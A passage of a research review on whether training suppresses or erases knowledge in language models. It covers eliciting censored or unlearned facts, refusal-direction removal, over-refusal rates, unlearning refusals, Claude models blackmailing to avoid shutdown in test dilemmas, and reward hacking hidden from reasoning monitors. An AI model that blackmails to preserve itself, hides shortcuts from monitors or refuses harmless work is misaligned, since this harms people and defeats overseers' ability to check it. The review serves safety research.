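Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, give some independent support for the role of noise in models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They split each fine-tuning update into a few strong directions and many weak ones that together look like random noise, then deleted the weak ones. This reversed about 81% of the damage to other abilities and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. But averaging the old and new weights reversed 76% and kept just as much accuracy, so removing part of almost any update may help. Both repairs need a copy of the original weights, so neither shows that the fine-tuned weights still held the lost abilities.

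Abro and Tahir delete the weak directions, while Palit and colleagues delete the strongest one. Both methods can help if a large common shift and scattered noise each damage old abilities.

### How quickly does a dropped language return?

Luo, Lee and colleagues also trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it had almost stopped writing French. To test whether it still understood French, they compared its hidden states for real sentences with those for the same sentences with the middle words shuffled. The two sets of hidden states became much more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was then losing its ability to understand French.

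They then retrained copies from different stages on both languages. The copy from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Copies from step 1,000 or later needed far more training, nearly as much as a model that had only learned English. French-only fine-tuning and an English–Turkish pair gave similar results.

The loss began early. A hundred steps covered 3.3 million tokens, about 0.1% as many as in the model's original training. The order of events matches the grammar experiments, but French was suppressed and still intact for only a short time. The researchers varied the learning rate only for the grammar, so the bilingual experiment doesn't show that noise caused the loss. They also did only one fine-tuning run for each language choice.

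Evidence from larger models is thin. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use one style of indentation or string formatting, showed a similar separation only in limited cases. A formatting habit is also much simpler than a body of dangerous knowledge. We therefore can't convert the step counts in this work into a safe or sufficient length of training for a large chat model.

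### What relearning speed can and can't show

Relearning can be slow even when the knowledge is still present. In the grammar experiments, longer fine-tuning made relearning slower, and the slowdown began while the representations were still intact. Continued fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable, so retraining had more suppression to undo. After the longest fine-tuning, the model relearned the three lower levels more slowly than a model trained from scratch learned them. These results come from a single random seed.

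*UNO* (2025) found the same ambiguity in image generators that had unlearned part of their data. Every unlearned model relearned forgotten images of handwritten digits more slowly than a model retrained without them, but relearned forgotten photographs of faces faster than the retrained model did. Relearning faster than a suitable control is good evidence of suppression, while slow relearning could mean either removal or very strong suppression. Testers need to examine the model's representations to tell which.

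In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested relearning and measured hidden states. They applied 100 successive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, to make it forget research abstracts and computer code. The table shows accuracy after gradient ascent without a retain loss, and after brief retraining on the forgotten material. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on that material and 65.5% on the material it was meant to keep.

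| Learning rate | Forget set: unlearned | Relearned | Retain set: unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

At the two lower rates, the model looked badly damaged but had lost little. At the highest rate, the damage was lasting, and the hidden states had moved about ten times as far or more. These results don't test the noise account, because gradient ascent also pushes steadily and without limit. They do show that harsher training can turn suppression into loss, and that this loss can include material the model should have kept.

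Xu and colleagues came closest to selective removal with a method that adds a retain loss and updates only influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5%, while accuracy on the retain set ended at 53.5%. But here they retrained the model on unrelated data, whereas in their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

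If the noise account is right, long training would probably be poorly selective, because random drift can damage any knowledge that the training data don't exercise, whether or not the developer wants to keep it. A chatbot fine-tuned until it lost the novelist's address might also have lost many other facts that never came up in the fine-tuning data.

### What would this predict for preference losses?

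Luo, Lee and colleagues studied only SFT, so any prediction for preference training is inference. The most direct prediction is that short DPO runs should end between the two timescales, when the behaviour is suppressed but its representations are intact. Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 results, in which toxic value vectors survived DPO, fit this. *CapTrack* (2026) also reports that DPO causes much less forgetting than instruction fine-tuning and can partly restore abilities that instruction fine-tuning had impaired. By the same reasoning, the brief SFT cleanups in the study of planted objectives may have only suppressed those objectives, so "erasure" may be the wrong word.

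Longer DPO runs are harder to predict. The DPO gradient shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, but with Adam the weights may keep drifting. If every gradient becomes a hundred times smaller, Adam's rescaling largely cancels the change, so the weights can still move by about the learning rate η per step.

But preference training could maintain the model's representations of unwanted text for as long as training lasts. DPO and NPO keep showing the model the unwanted answers, and it has to recognise them to give them a low probability. In the grammar experiments, the fine-tuning sequences never contained a deleted rule, so nothing rewarded the model for continuing to recognise one.

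GRPO should behave differently again. Once the model stops producing an unwanted answer, that answer disappears from the training data, as the deleted rules did. When every sampled answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the prompt contributes no reward gradient, and so none of that noise. Whether representations decay would then depend on how much the model is still learning from other prompts.

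Researchers could test these predictions by training the same model with DPO at several learning rates and probing for the suppressed knowledge throughout. If noise causes the knowledge to be lost, a tenfold lower learning rate should make it last about 100 times as many steps.

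## Can suppressed knowledge be brought back out?

The most direct way to show that training only suppressed a fact is to get the model to state it. Suppose a chatbot won't give a novelist's address, but a tester finds a prompt that makes it write the correct street and house number. If neither the prompt nor any further training contained the address, the model must have retained it, because it would be very unlikely to guess a full address by chance.

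Failing to find a prompt that brings out a fact is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a test brings out a fact 40% of the time when the model still holds it, and appears to do so 2% of the time when the model doesn't, through luck or scoring errors. If the model is 50% likely to hold the fact before the test, a success raises that probability to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%. A failure lowers it only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.98), or about 38%. Further failures lower it more, but similar prompts tend to fail for the same reason, so a hundred of them may add little evidence.

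A success is also weaker evidence that the model kept the knowledge if the test hints at the answer. If hints raise the rate of false successes from 2% to 30%, a success brings the probability that the model still has the knowledge to only 57%. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that common tests can both overstate and understate what a model has forgotten.

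Politically censored models are good for studying recovery because the facts they withhold are well documented and harmless to publish, and because researchers didn't have to train in the suppression themselves.

### Recovering censored facts

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models from Chinese developers that often refuse questions or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Most of the work uses two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

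GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, and Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the final test. A refusal counted as moderately accurate, so the selection favoured questions that drew false answers over those the model always refused.

To find out what a truthful answer would contain, the researchers put each question to GPT-4.1-mini 20 times and split the answers into single claims. They kept claims that appeared at least three times and that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged correct, which left more than 1,500 facts. One was that the police detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2008 for helping to draft Charter 08, which called for democratic freedoms.

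The researchers then sampled ten answers per question with each method. They counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. The table gives the percentage of facts recovered.

| Model | Ordinary question | Text continuation | Sixteen examples | Honesty fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 73.2 |
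| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 | – |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 | – |

In text continuation, the model completes an unfinished document instead of replying in a chat. The document shows a censored AI dodging the question and then introduces an unbiased AI. The sixteen examples pair questions on unrelated subjects with the model's own truthful answers. Honesty fine-tuning uses conversations, also on unrelated subjects, in which an assistant is open about whether its previous answer was honest.

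No method was best for every model, and none recovered everything. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97.8%, but it had an advantage because the facts came from its own answers.

False statements mostly fell, but they should have increased if a method raised these scores just by making a model write more and hit on more true statements by chance. In Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty fine-tuning cut the share of facts that the model contradicted from 44% to 20%. In DeepSeek-R1, text continuation cut it from 25% to 2%.

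Earlier studies had uncovered hidden knowledge by having the model continue the user's side of the conversation. Here, that method recovered less than ordinary questions did, with scores of 53.6% in Qwen3-32B and 18.4% in Qwen3-VL-8B. A tester who tried only this method would have greatly underestimated the models' knowledge.

The sixteen examples seem to work mainly by filling the model's context, since random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also made answers notably more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the effect of censorship training may weaken in longer conversations. This would make sense if developers had trained mostly on single questions, because suppression is least reliable where training data are sparse.

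The models could also identify many of their own falsehoods. When asked to judge an answer as if another model had written it, Qwen3-32B distinguished truthful answers from untruthful ones with a balanced accuracy of 86%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 92%.

Asking in a different language is sometimes enough to bring out suppressed knowledge. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that GLM-Z1-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese.

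Frank also tried to remove the censorship by deleting an internal direction that separates politically sensitive questions from others. The paper reports that three of four models then gave accurate answers, but they had already given many before the deletion. In human ratings of 32 answers, the number that were fully accurate rose only from 15 to 17. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, only 1% of the answers were accurate after the deletion, and 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank attributes this to the deleted direction also carrying facts about the topic. If so, the deletion itself removed those facts, and the result cannot show whether censorship training had already removed them.

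### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

A reasoning model's chain of thought is another place to look for suppressed knowledge, because a fact may appear there but not in the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 sensitive topics. The topics came from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese authorities have censored.

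Only 12 topics produced no answer. Four requests returned an error message and eight came back empty. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the chain of thought contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

These 72 cases are good evidence of evasion but weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The words Qiu and colleagues counted came from the prompt, so a chain of thought that merely repeated the question would contain them.

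In a second comparison, Qiu and colleagues gave each chain of thought to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. On topics about specific events, R1's actual answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "fact" that appeared in V3's. But V3 is a different model responding to a different prompt, and it also used neutral words such as "core" and "dimension" more often, so part of the gap may be stylistic. Checking both texts for particular facts, as Casademunt and colleagues did with answers, would be a more direct test.

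### Comparing true and false statements

A model can favour a true statement without ever writing it. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, measured this preference for 31 facts about sensitive topics. Each fact comes with a short context c and several false alternatives, such as that the 1989 gathering in Tiananmen Square was a celebration that ended peacefully. The score is

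$$\text{margin}=\log P(\text{true}\mid c)-\max_i\,\log P(\text{false}_i\mid c)$$

A positive margin means that the model assigns a higher probability to the true statement than to every false one. Qwen3-8B-Base had a positive margin for 14 of the 31 facts, including 8 of the 9 with neutral wording but only 1 of the 5 with provocative wording. Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge and suppresses it as the wording becomes more hostile.

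The comparison doesn't establish this, because the facts change along with the wording. The neutral statement about Tiananmen is that the government sent in the army, while the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre. The model may have learned the first fact better. The log-probabilities are also sums over all tokens, which favours shorter statements.

Sanchez then froze the model and trained an adapter, a small network that adjusts the final hidden state before the model scores the next token. For each of three model sizes, Sanchez trained the adapter on 15 of the facts and tested it on the other 16, using five random splits. The adapter corrected all 15 training facts every time. On the test facts, its average success rate ranged from 11% to 39%, depending on the model's size and the adapter's design.

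Only results on the test facts can count as recovery, since training supplied the others. Even these results are hard to interpret, because the true statements tend to be more critical of the Chinese government than the false ones, and the adapter could have learned to prefer criticism. Adding equally critical false statements would test this. The paper also gives two very different baselines, 45% of all 31 facts and 6.5% of the test facts without the adapter. If the 45% figure is the right comparison, the adapter made the 8-billion-parameter model worse on the test facts.

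Sanchez checked the correction's effect on other knowledge using ten general facts, but the training loss explicitly penalised errors on those same facts. The model still favoured the truth on all ten, which provides no evidence about the rest of its knowledge.

### Six models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge

Recovery matters more when developers want to remove dangerous knowledge. A small 2026 project tested six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method for unlearning hazardous biology. The original model correctly answered 73.2% of multiple-choice questions on the subject, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

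The project first tested whether the models still had the answers but refused to give them. Only one version, which combined RMU with an addition called ILU, had a refusal mechanism that the tester could switch off cleanly. Switching it off cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but didn't improve accuracy on the biology questions. The margin of error ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

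Two other tests each raised the same model's accuracy from about 34% to 58% without supplying any biology, which suggests that the model still had knowledge the earlier testing had missed. One disrupted an internal change that unlearning had made, and the other trained the model briefly on unrelated material. The next table shows accuracy before and after the unrelated training, with a broad test of academic knowledge as a control.

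| Unlearning method | Biology: before | After | General: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| "I don't know" training | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |

The results are clearest for RMU, where unrelated training returned accuracy on biology almost to its original level. General accuracy fell slightly, so the training hadn't simply made the model better at tests. The comparison with general accuracy matters because of cases like GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent with a retain loss. Unlearning had left that model guessing on every subject, and the unrelated training restored biology and general knowledge together. The biology knowledge may well have survived unlearning, but the result doesn't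 show that unlearning had suppressed it selectively.

As a further control, the project disrupted random or matched parts of the models' internal states. This produced no significant recovery, so the effect depended on the particular change that unlearning had made. The project also put the original Llama model through the same unrelated training for comparison.

Multiple-choice scores still overstated the recovery. Both NPO models produced incoherent text, so their higher scores may reflect a changed preference among answer letters. For the two RMU models, the project examined written explanations, which supported only 40% to 47% of the answers that became correct after the internal disruption. Explanations supported only 60% to 63% of even the answers that had been correct throughout, so some of the problem came from damage that unlearning had already done.

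Conversely, direct questions can miss knowledge that remains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that five unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, generally leaked more when questions required several linked facts. For example, a model might work out the novelist's address from the address of the bakery downstairs.

### Ruling out other explanations

A fact may fail to return because the model never learned it, especially if the model is small. We therefore can't assume that censorship explains the 27% of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B didn't produce after honesty fine-tuning. Testing the model from before alignment training would help, provided that testers try just as hard to draw out the facts. For unlearning, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing the model's internal representations with those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. Similar representations are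 much stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed than similar answers alone.

Companies sometimes place a filter between the model and the user to withhold answers, and getting past it shows nothing about what fine-tuning did. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service, where the error messages probably came from such a filter. Running the downloaded weights directly rules this out. Frank did so with nine models and still found censorship, as did Casademunt and colleagues with the two Qwen3 models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carries over to models trained on its outputs, which a filter alone wouldn't explain.

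Even when the suppression is inside the model, it may not come from alignment training. If the pretraining text mostly repeats an official account, a model may give that account before any alignment training. Sanchez's main measurements use base models, so alignment fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the preference for false statements. Comparing the same model before and after alignment can separate the effects of pretraining from those of alignment.

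The test itself can also help a model guess the answer. Casademunt and colleagues' unfinished document implies that the truth differs from the official Chinese account. A model could use that hint to guess that the police used force at a protest, but not that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996. The sixteen examples contain no such hint, and in three of the five models they recovered about as many facts as the document did, or more.

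Feng and colleagues show how large this kind of help can be. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU's fictitious authors were created, on multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other authors, who had not appeared in its training data. Patterns in the questions must have helped, so the same rise in an unlearned model wouldn't prove that it had retained any of the facts. A control model that was never trained on the facts shows how much of an improvement the test itself causes, which is why the relearning experiments described earlier used such controls.

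Automatically optimised prompts can carry answers too. Feng and colleagues estimate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to encode the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions. In one of their experiments on hazardous biology, an unlearned model given an optimised prompt scored 53.9% on multiple-choice questions but only 26.3% when it had to write the answers out. They recommend limiting how much information a test may supply and checking several answer formats.

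Probing a model's internals avoids some of these problems but creates others. Frank trained linear probes on 48 prompts, each represented by about 4,000 numbers. The probes separated sensitive from ordinary questions perfectly, but they did equally well when Frank shuffled the labels. With so many numbers and so few examples, a probe can fit even arbitrary labels, so a perfect score isn't evidence of a real distinction in the model. Testing on topics left out of the probe's training is more informative, because probes trained on shuffled labels then score no better than chance. Even a valid probe may find information that the model can't use, as *Association Restoration Test* (2026) points out, so testers still have to intervene in the model and see whether the correct answer comes back.

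## Why does suppression reach harmless requests and miss harmful ones?

A model that still holds a fact it should withhold must also learn when to withhold it. The training data contain a limited set of cases, which usually fit more than one rule. The model can therefore learn a rule that withholds the fact in response to some new harmless requests and reveals it in response to some new harmful ones.

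Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to withhold the novelist's home address. In the training data, every request it should refuse contains the word "address" and would reveal where she lives, and every request it should answer does neither. Give each request a 1 or a 0 for each property, and let the chatbot refuse when a weighted sum is above zero. The rule that separates the training examples by the widest margin is

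$$\text{score} = (\text{says "address"}) + (\text{reveals her home}) - 1$$

| Request | Says "address" | Reveals her home | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is her home address? (in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What was her first novel? (in training) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| What is her publisher's address? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Which street does she live on? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two properties always occurred together, so the rule gives them equal weight, and both new requests fall on the boundary. Moving the threshold in either direction classifies one of them correctly and the other incorrectly. But if the developer adds the question about the publisher to the training data, with an ordinary answer, the widest-margin rule becomes 2 × (reveals her home) − 1. This rule classifies all four requests correctly, including the one about her street, which was not in the training data.

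A real model can use far more properties, and its earlier training affects which ones it uses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then gave them alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

### Measuring over-refusal

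Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A developer who tests a model only on harmful requests can't detect it, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. XSTest, a benchmark that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, combines 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones that use similar words. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process but not how to kill a person. If training raises the refusal rate on both sets by the same amount, it has probably made the model refuse more often without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

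Ordinary SFT on safety data can sharply raise the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests, as it did in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, but released models can have high rates too. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) reports XSTest results for two released chat models. Mistral-7B refused 42% of the harmless prompts and Qwen2.5-7B refused 51.5%.

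These figures may be too high because the AI judge was told to count any deflection as a refusal, including an answer that called a request unethical. Every score is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is impossible with 250 prompts, so the test can't have used exactly the 250 harmless ones. Both models are also small and open, so their rates may differ from those of the leading models of 2026.

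The obvious remedy is to train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with full answers, as in the example of the publisher's address. Another is to train the model to consider what a request is for before answering, as Nguyen and colleagues did. OpenAI introduced a third approach, safe completion, with GPT-5 in 2025. In this approach, training grades the safety of the model's answer instead of teaching the model to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable. The model can then give general information about a sensitive subject and leave out the dangerous details.

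### Withheld or lost?

When a model refuses a question, testers can check whether it still knows the answer by rewording the question so that it doesn't trigger a refusal. They can do the same for other benchmark answers lost after fine-tuning.

In an experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. A tester who saw only the second set of answers might have concluded that the model had never learned the material.

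The researchers traced the errors to the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option from the question. Internal features that detect harm interacted with features associated with refusal, and together they reduced these heads' attention to the correct option. When the researchers counteracted a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%, so the model still had the knowledge to answer nearly every question. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

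Here the user had announced a harmful purpose, so withholding the answer was arguably right. But if a model misread a harmless question as dangerous, the same mechanism could make it look ignorant, much as leaked "I don't know" answers did in unlearning. This error is harder to notice than an open refusal because the user gets a wrong answer with no sign that anything was withheld.

### Unlearning refusals in one domain

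Mushtaq and colleagues studied the reverse kind of suppression, in which a model should stop refusing in one domain but keep refusing in others. A company might want this for a medical chatbot, which has to answer questions that a general assistant should decline.

They collected a model's own refusals and used NPO to make them less likely, so training required no harmful answers. One experiment targeted cybersecurity, with 620 refusals from Mistral-7B and 700 from Qwen2.5-7B. The other targeted physical safety, with 637 prompts from public benchmarks. To limit damage to other abilities, they chose a checkpoint of each model whose score on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%.

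Unlearning the cybersecurity refusals lowered the refusal rate for cybersecurity requests from 67% to 6% in Mistral and from 93% to 10% in Qwen. Refusals of requests about physical safety also fell, from 94% to 64% in Mistral and from 98% to 91% in Qwen.

The effects of unlearning the safety refusals spread much further. The next table gives refusal rates in percent, except for bias and toxicity, where it gives the percentage of answers without biased or toxic content. "Retained" means a second version of the training that also rewarded refusals in the other domains.

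| Prompts | Mistral: before | Unlearned | Retained | Qwen: before | Unlearned | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
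| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Harmless (XSTest) | 42.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 |

Cybersecurity refusals fell by as much as the targeted ones, about 57 points in Mistral and 80 in Qwen, although the training data wasn't meant to include any cybersecurity prompts. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about a point or less. The early stopping rule partly guaranteed that the drop would be small, but the result still shows that a model's refusals can change drastically with little change in its academic knowledge.

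Mushtaq and colleagues describe the spread as *emergent misalignment*, a term other researchers had introduced for models that turned broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. The bias results fit the term best, because in the other domains a lower refusal rate could simply mean that the model had become more compliant. When asked which of two friends was a religious extremist, given only that one was Buddhist and the other Muslim, Qwen originally declined to label either. After the safety unlearning, it suggested the Muslim friend.

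The team compared the domains' internal representations in Mistral to explain why the safety unlearning spread further. For each domain, they took 200 prompts, found the main direction of variation in the hidden states at the fifth layer, and checked how closely prompts from other domains lined up with it. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with every other domain. This matches the pattern of damage and what Ren and Sutherland's analysis of shared parameters would predict. But there were only two unlearning experiments to explain, so many other measures might have matched too.

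Another possible cause is that the "refusals" in the training data included sound advice. The judge's instructions count a harmless answer to a harmful question as a refusal, and when Qwen was asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it explained why not. Unlearning such answers pushes the model away from good advice as well as from refusing, which could affect more than its willingness to discuss forbidden subjects.

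### How well did retained refusals contain the damage?

The added loss was ordinary SFT on refusals drawn equally from the other domains and on harmless examples from a general instruction dataset. It works like the retain loss in knowledge unlearning. The team tried one, two and three retained examples per example to unlearn and reported the best results.

The results section describes the evidence as mixed, which is more accurate than the abstract's claim that the retained examples largely restored alignment. In Mistral, the cybersecurity refusal rate returned to slightly above its original level, but in Qwen it recovered only about half of what it had lost. On bias, the retained examples undid 30% of the damage in Mistral and 21% in Qwen. Privacy refusals in Qwen didn't recover at all.

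The forget term affected how well the remedy worked. The team also fine-tuned Mistral on harmful answers to the safety prompts and added the same kind of retained examples. The bias score then stayed at 96%, compared with 56.5% with NPO. Cybersecurity refusals rose from 67% to 99%, while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 42% to 11.5%. So over-refusal can fall while correct refusals in another domain rise, which moving a single threshold could not achieve. However, the MMLU score fell by three points, and some of the drop in over-refusal may have come from the deliberate suppression of safety refusals, since many XSTest prompts sound like threats of violence.

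A developer can list seven domains and collect refusals for the model to retain in each, but can't collect examples for situations that nobody has thought of.

### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Most of the safety data consisted of chats in which a user asked for something harmful, but models then began to work as agents that read emails and use software tools. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, although it would have refused to help a user blackmail someone.

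Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations the safety data didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so the suppression depended partly on the character's name.

They first tried training on cases like the tests. They generated tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI agent could advance its goal by unethical means, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent didn't do so. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

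They then produced new transcripts by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and deleted these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the model made the same choices as before but discussed the ethics of the situation more. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

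Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the model's score on the test but brought no improvement on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem. *nostalgebraist's shortform* calls the general pattern "brittle alignment to specific cases". The model has in effect memorised the tested situations as exceptions and misbehaves in others, just as a model may refuse to give the novelist's "address" and then name her street. This can happen without any intention to deceive the testers.

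### Advice and documents

Training on data that looked much less like the test gave better results. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model, which has no tools, only gives advice. After training on 3 million tokens of these conversations, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 1% of the tests. Reaching that rate with test-like dilemmas had required 85 million tokens. Sonnet 4 trained on the advice data also did better on an older version of the audit than the models trained on those dilemmas.

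Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents before any chat training. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, none specifically about blackmail. Training on a large mixture of the two reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

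Even superficial variety in the training prompts helped. The team added descriptions of useless tools to chat prompts containing harmful requests and varied the instructions that came before the user's message. The model improved faster on the agent tests when reinforcement learning included these prompts than when it used the plain chats alone. In terms of the earlier example, the added tools break the link between "this is a plain chat" and "behave well".

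These gains have limits. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when models trained on the constitution gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The gap persisted in the finished model Claude Opus 4.5.

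OpenAI's tests also suggest that good behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to behaviour in another. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) compares scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107, where 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically. That is more than chance would produce, so the tests overlap slightly in what they measure.

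### Suppressing the mention of a behaviour

Training can also miss its target by changing the wording of a behaviour without removing it. Mushtaq and colleagues first tried to unlearn Qwen's safety refusals by using NPO to train a small set of added weights. This made the usual wording of the refusals unlikely, but some refusals came back in another form. Asked about walking off the side of an apartment block, the model replied with a short program whose answer was always "False". It answered the question about the fork and the socket with a web server's "403 Forbidden" page.

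The consequences are more serious when developers rely on the suppressed text to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any released model.

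Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the penalty had access to the model's reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same.

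If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126. The mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so the 61% figure doesn't mean that 61% of the openly discussed shortcuts disappeared. The unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Most shortcuts were therefore still visible to someone reading the reasoning.

The formula for the ideal solution shows why this happens. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at half of its tasks, openly takes a shortcut on 44%, and takes a shortcut without mentioning it on 6%. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, so its average reward is 0.4. A shortcut always gets a reward of 1, but mentioning it carries a penalty of 1.

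| Behaviour | Reference | Reward | Ideal, β = 1 | Ideal, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Open shortcut | 0.44 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Unmentioned shortcut | 0.06 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

With weak optimisation (β = 1), the penalty seems to help, because shortcuts fall from 50% to 45% of the total. With stronger optimisation, they rise to 60%, and most are hidden. The objective suppresses what the penalty detects, which here is only the mention of a shortcut.

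Google says it therefore avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but that may not always be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes toy experiments in which a model was penalised only for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too. The same parameters produce both texts, so suppression can spread from one to the other just as it spreads between domains. Google's comparison run didn't show this spread, perhaps because the penalty or the tasks differed.

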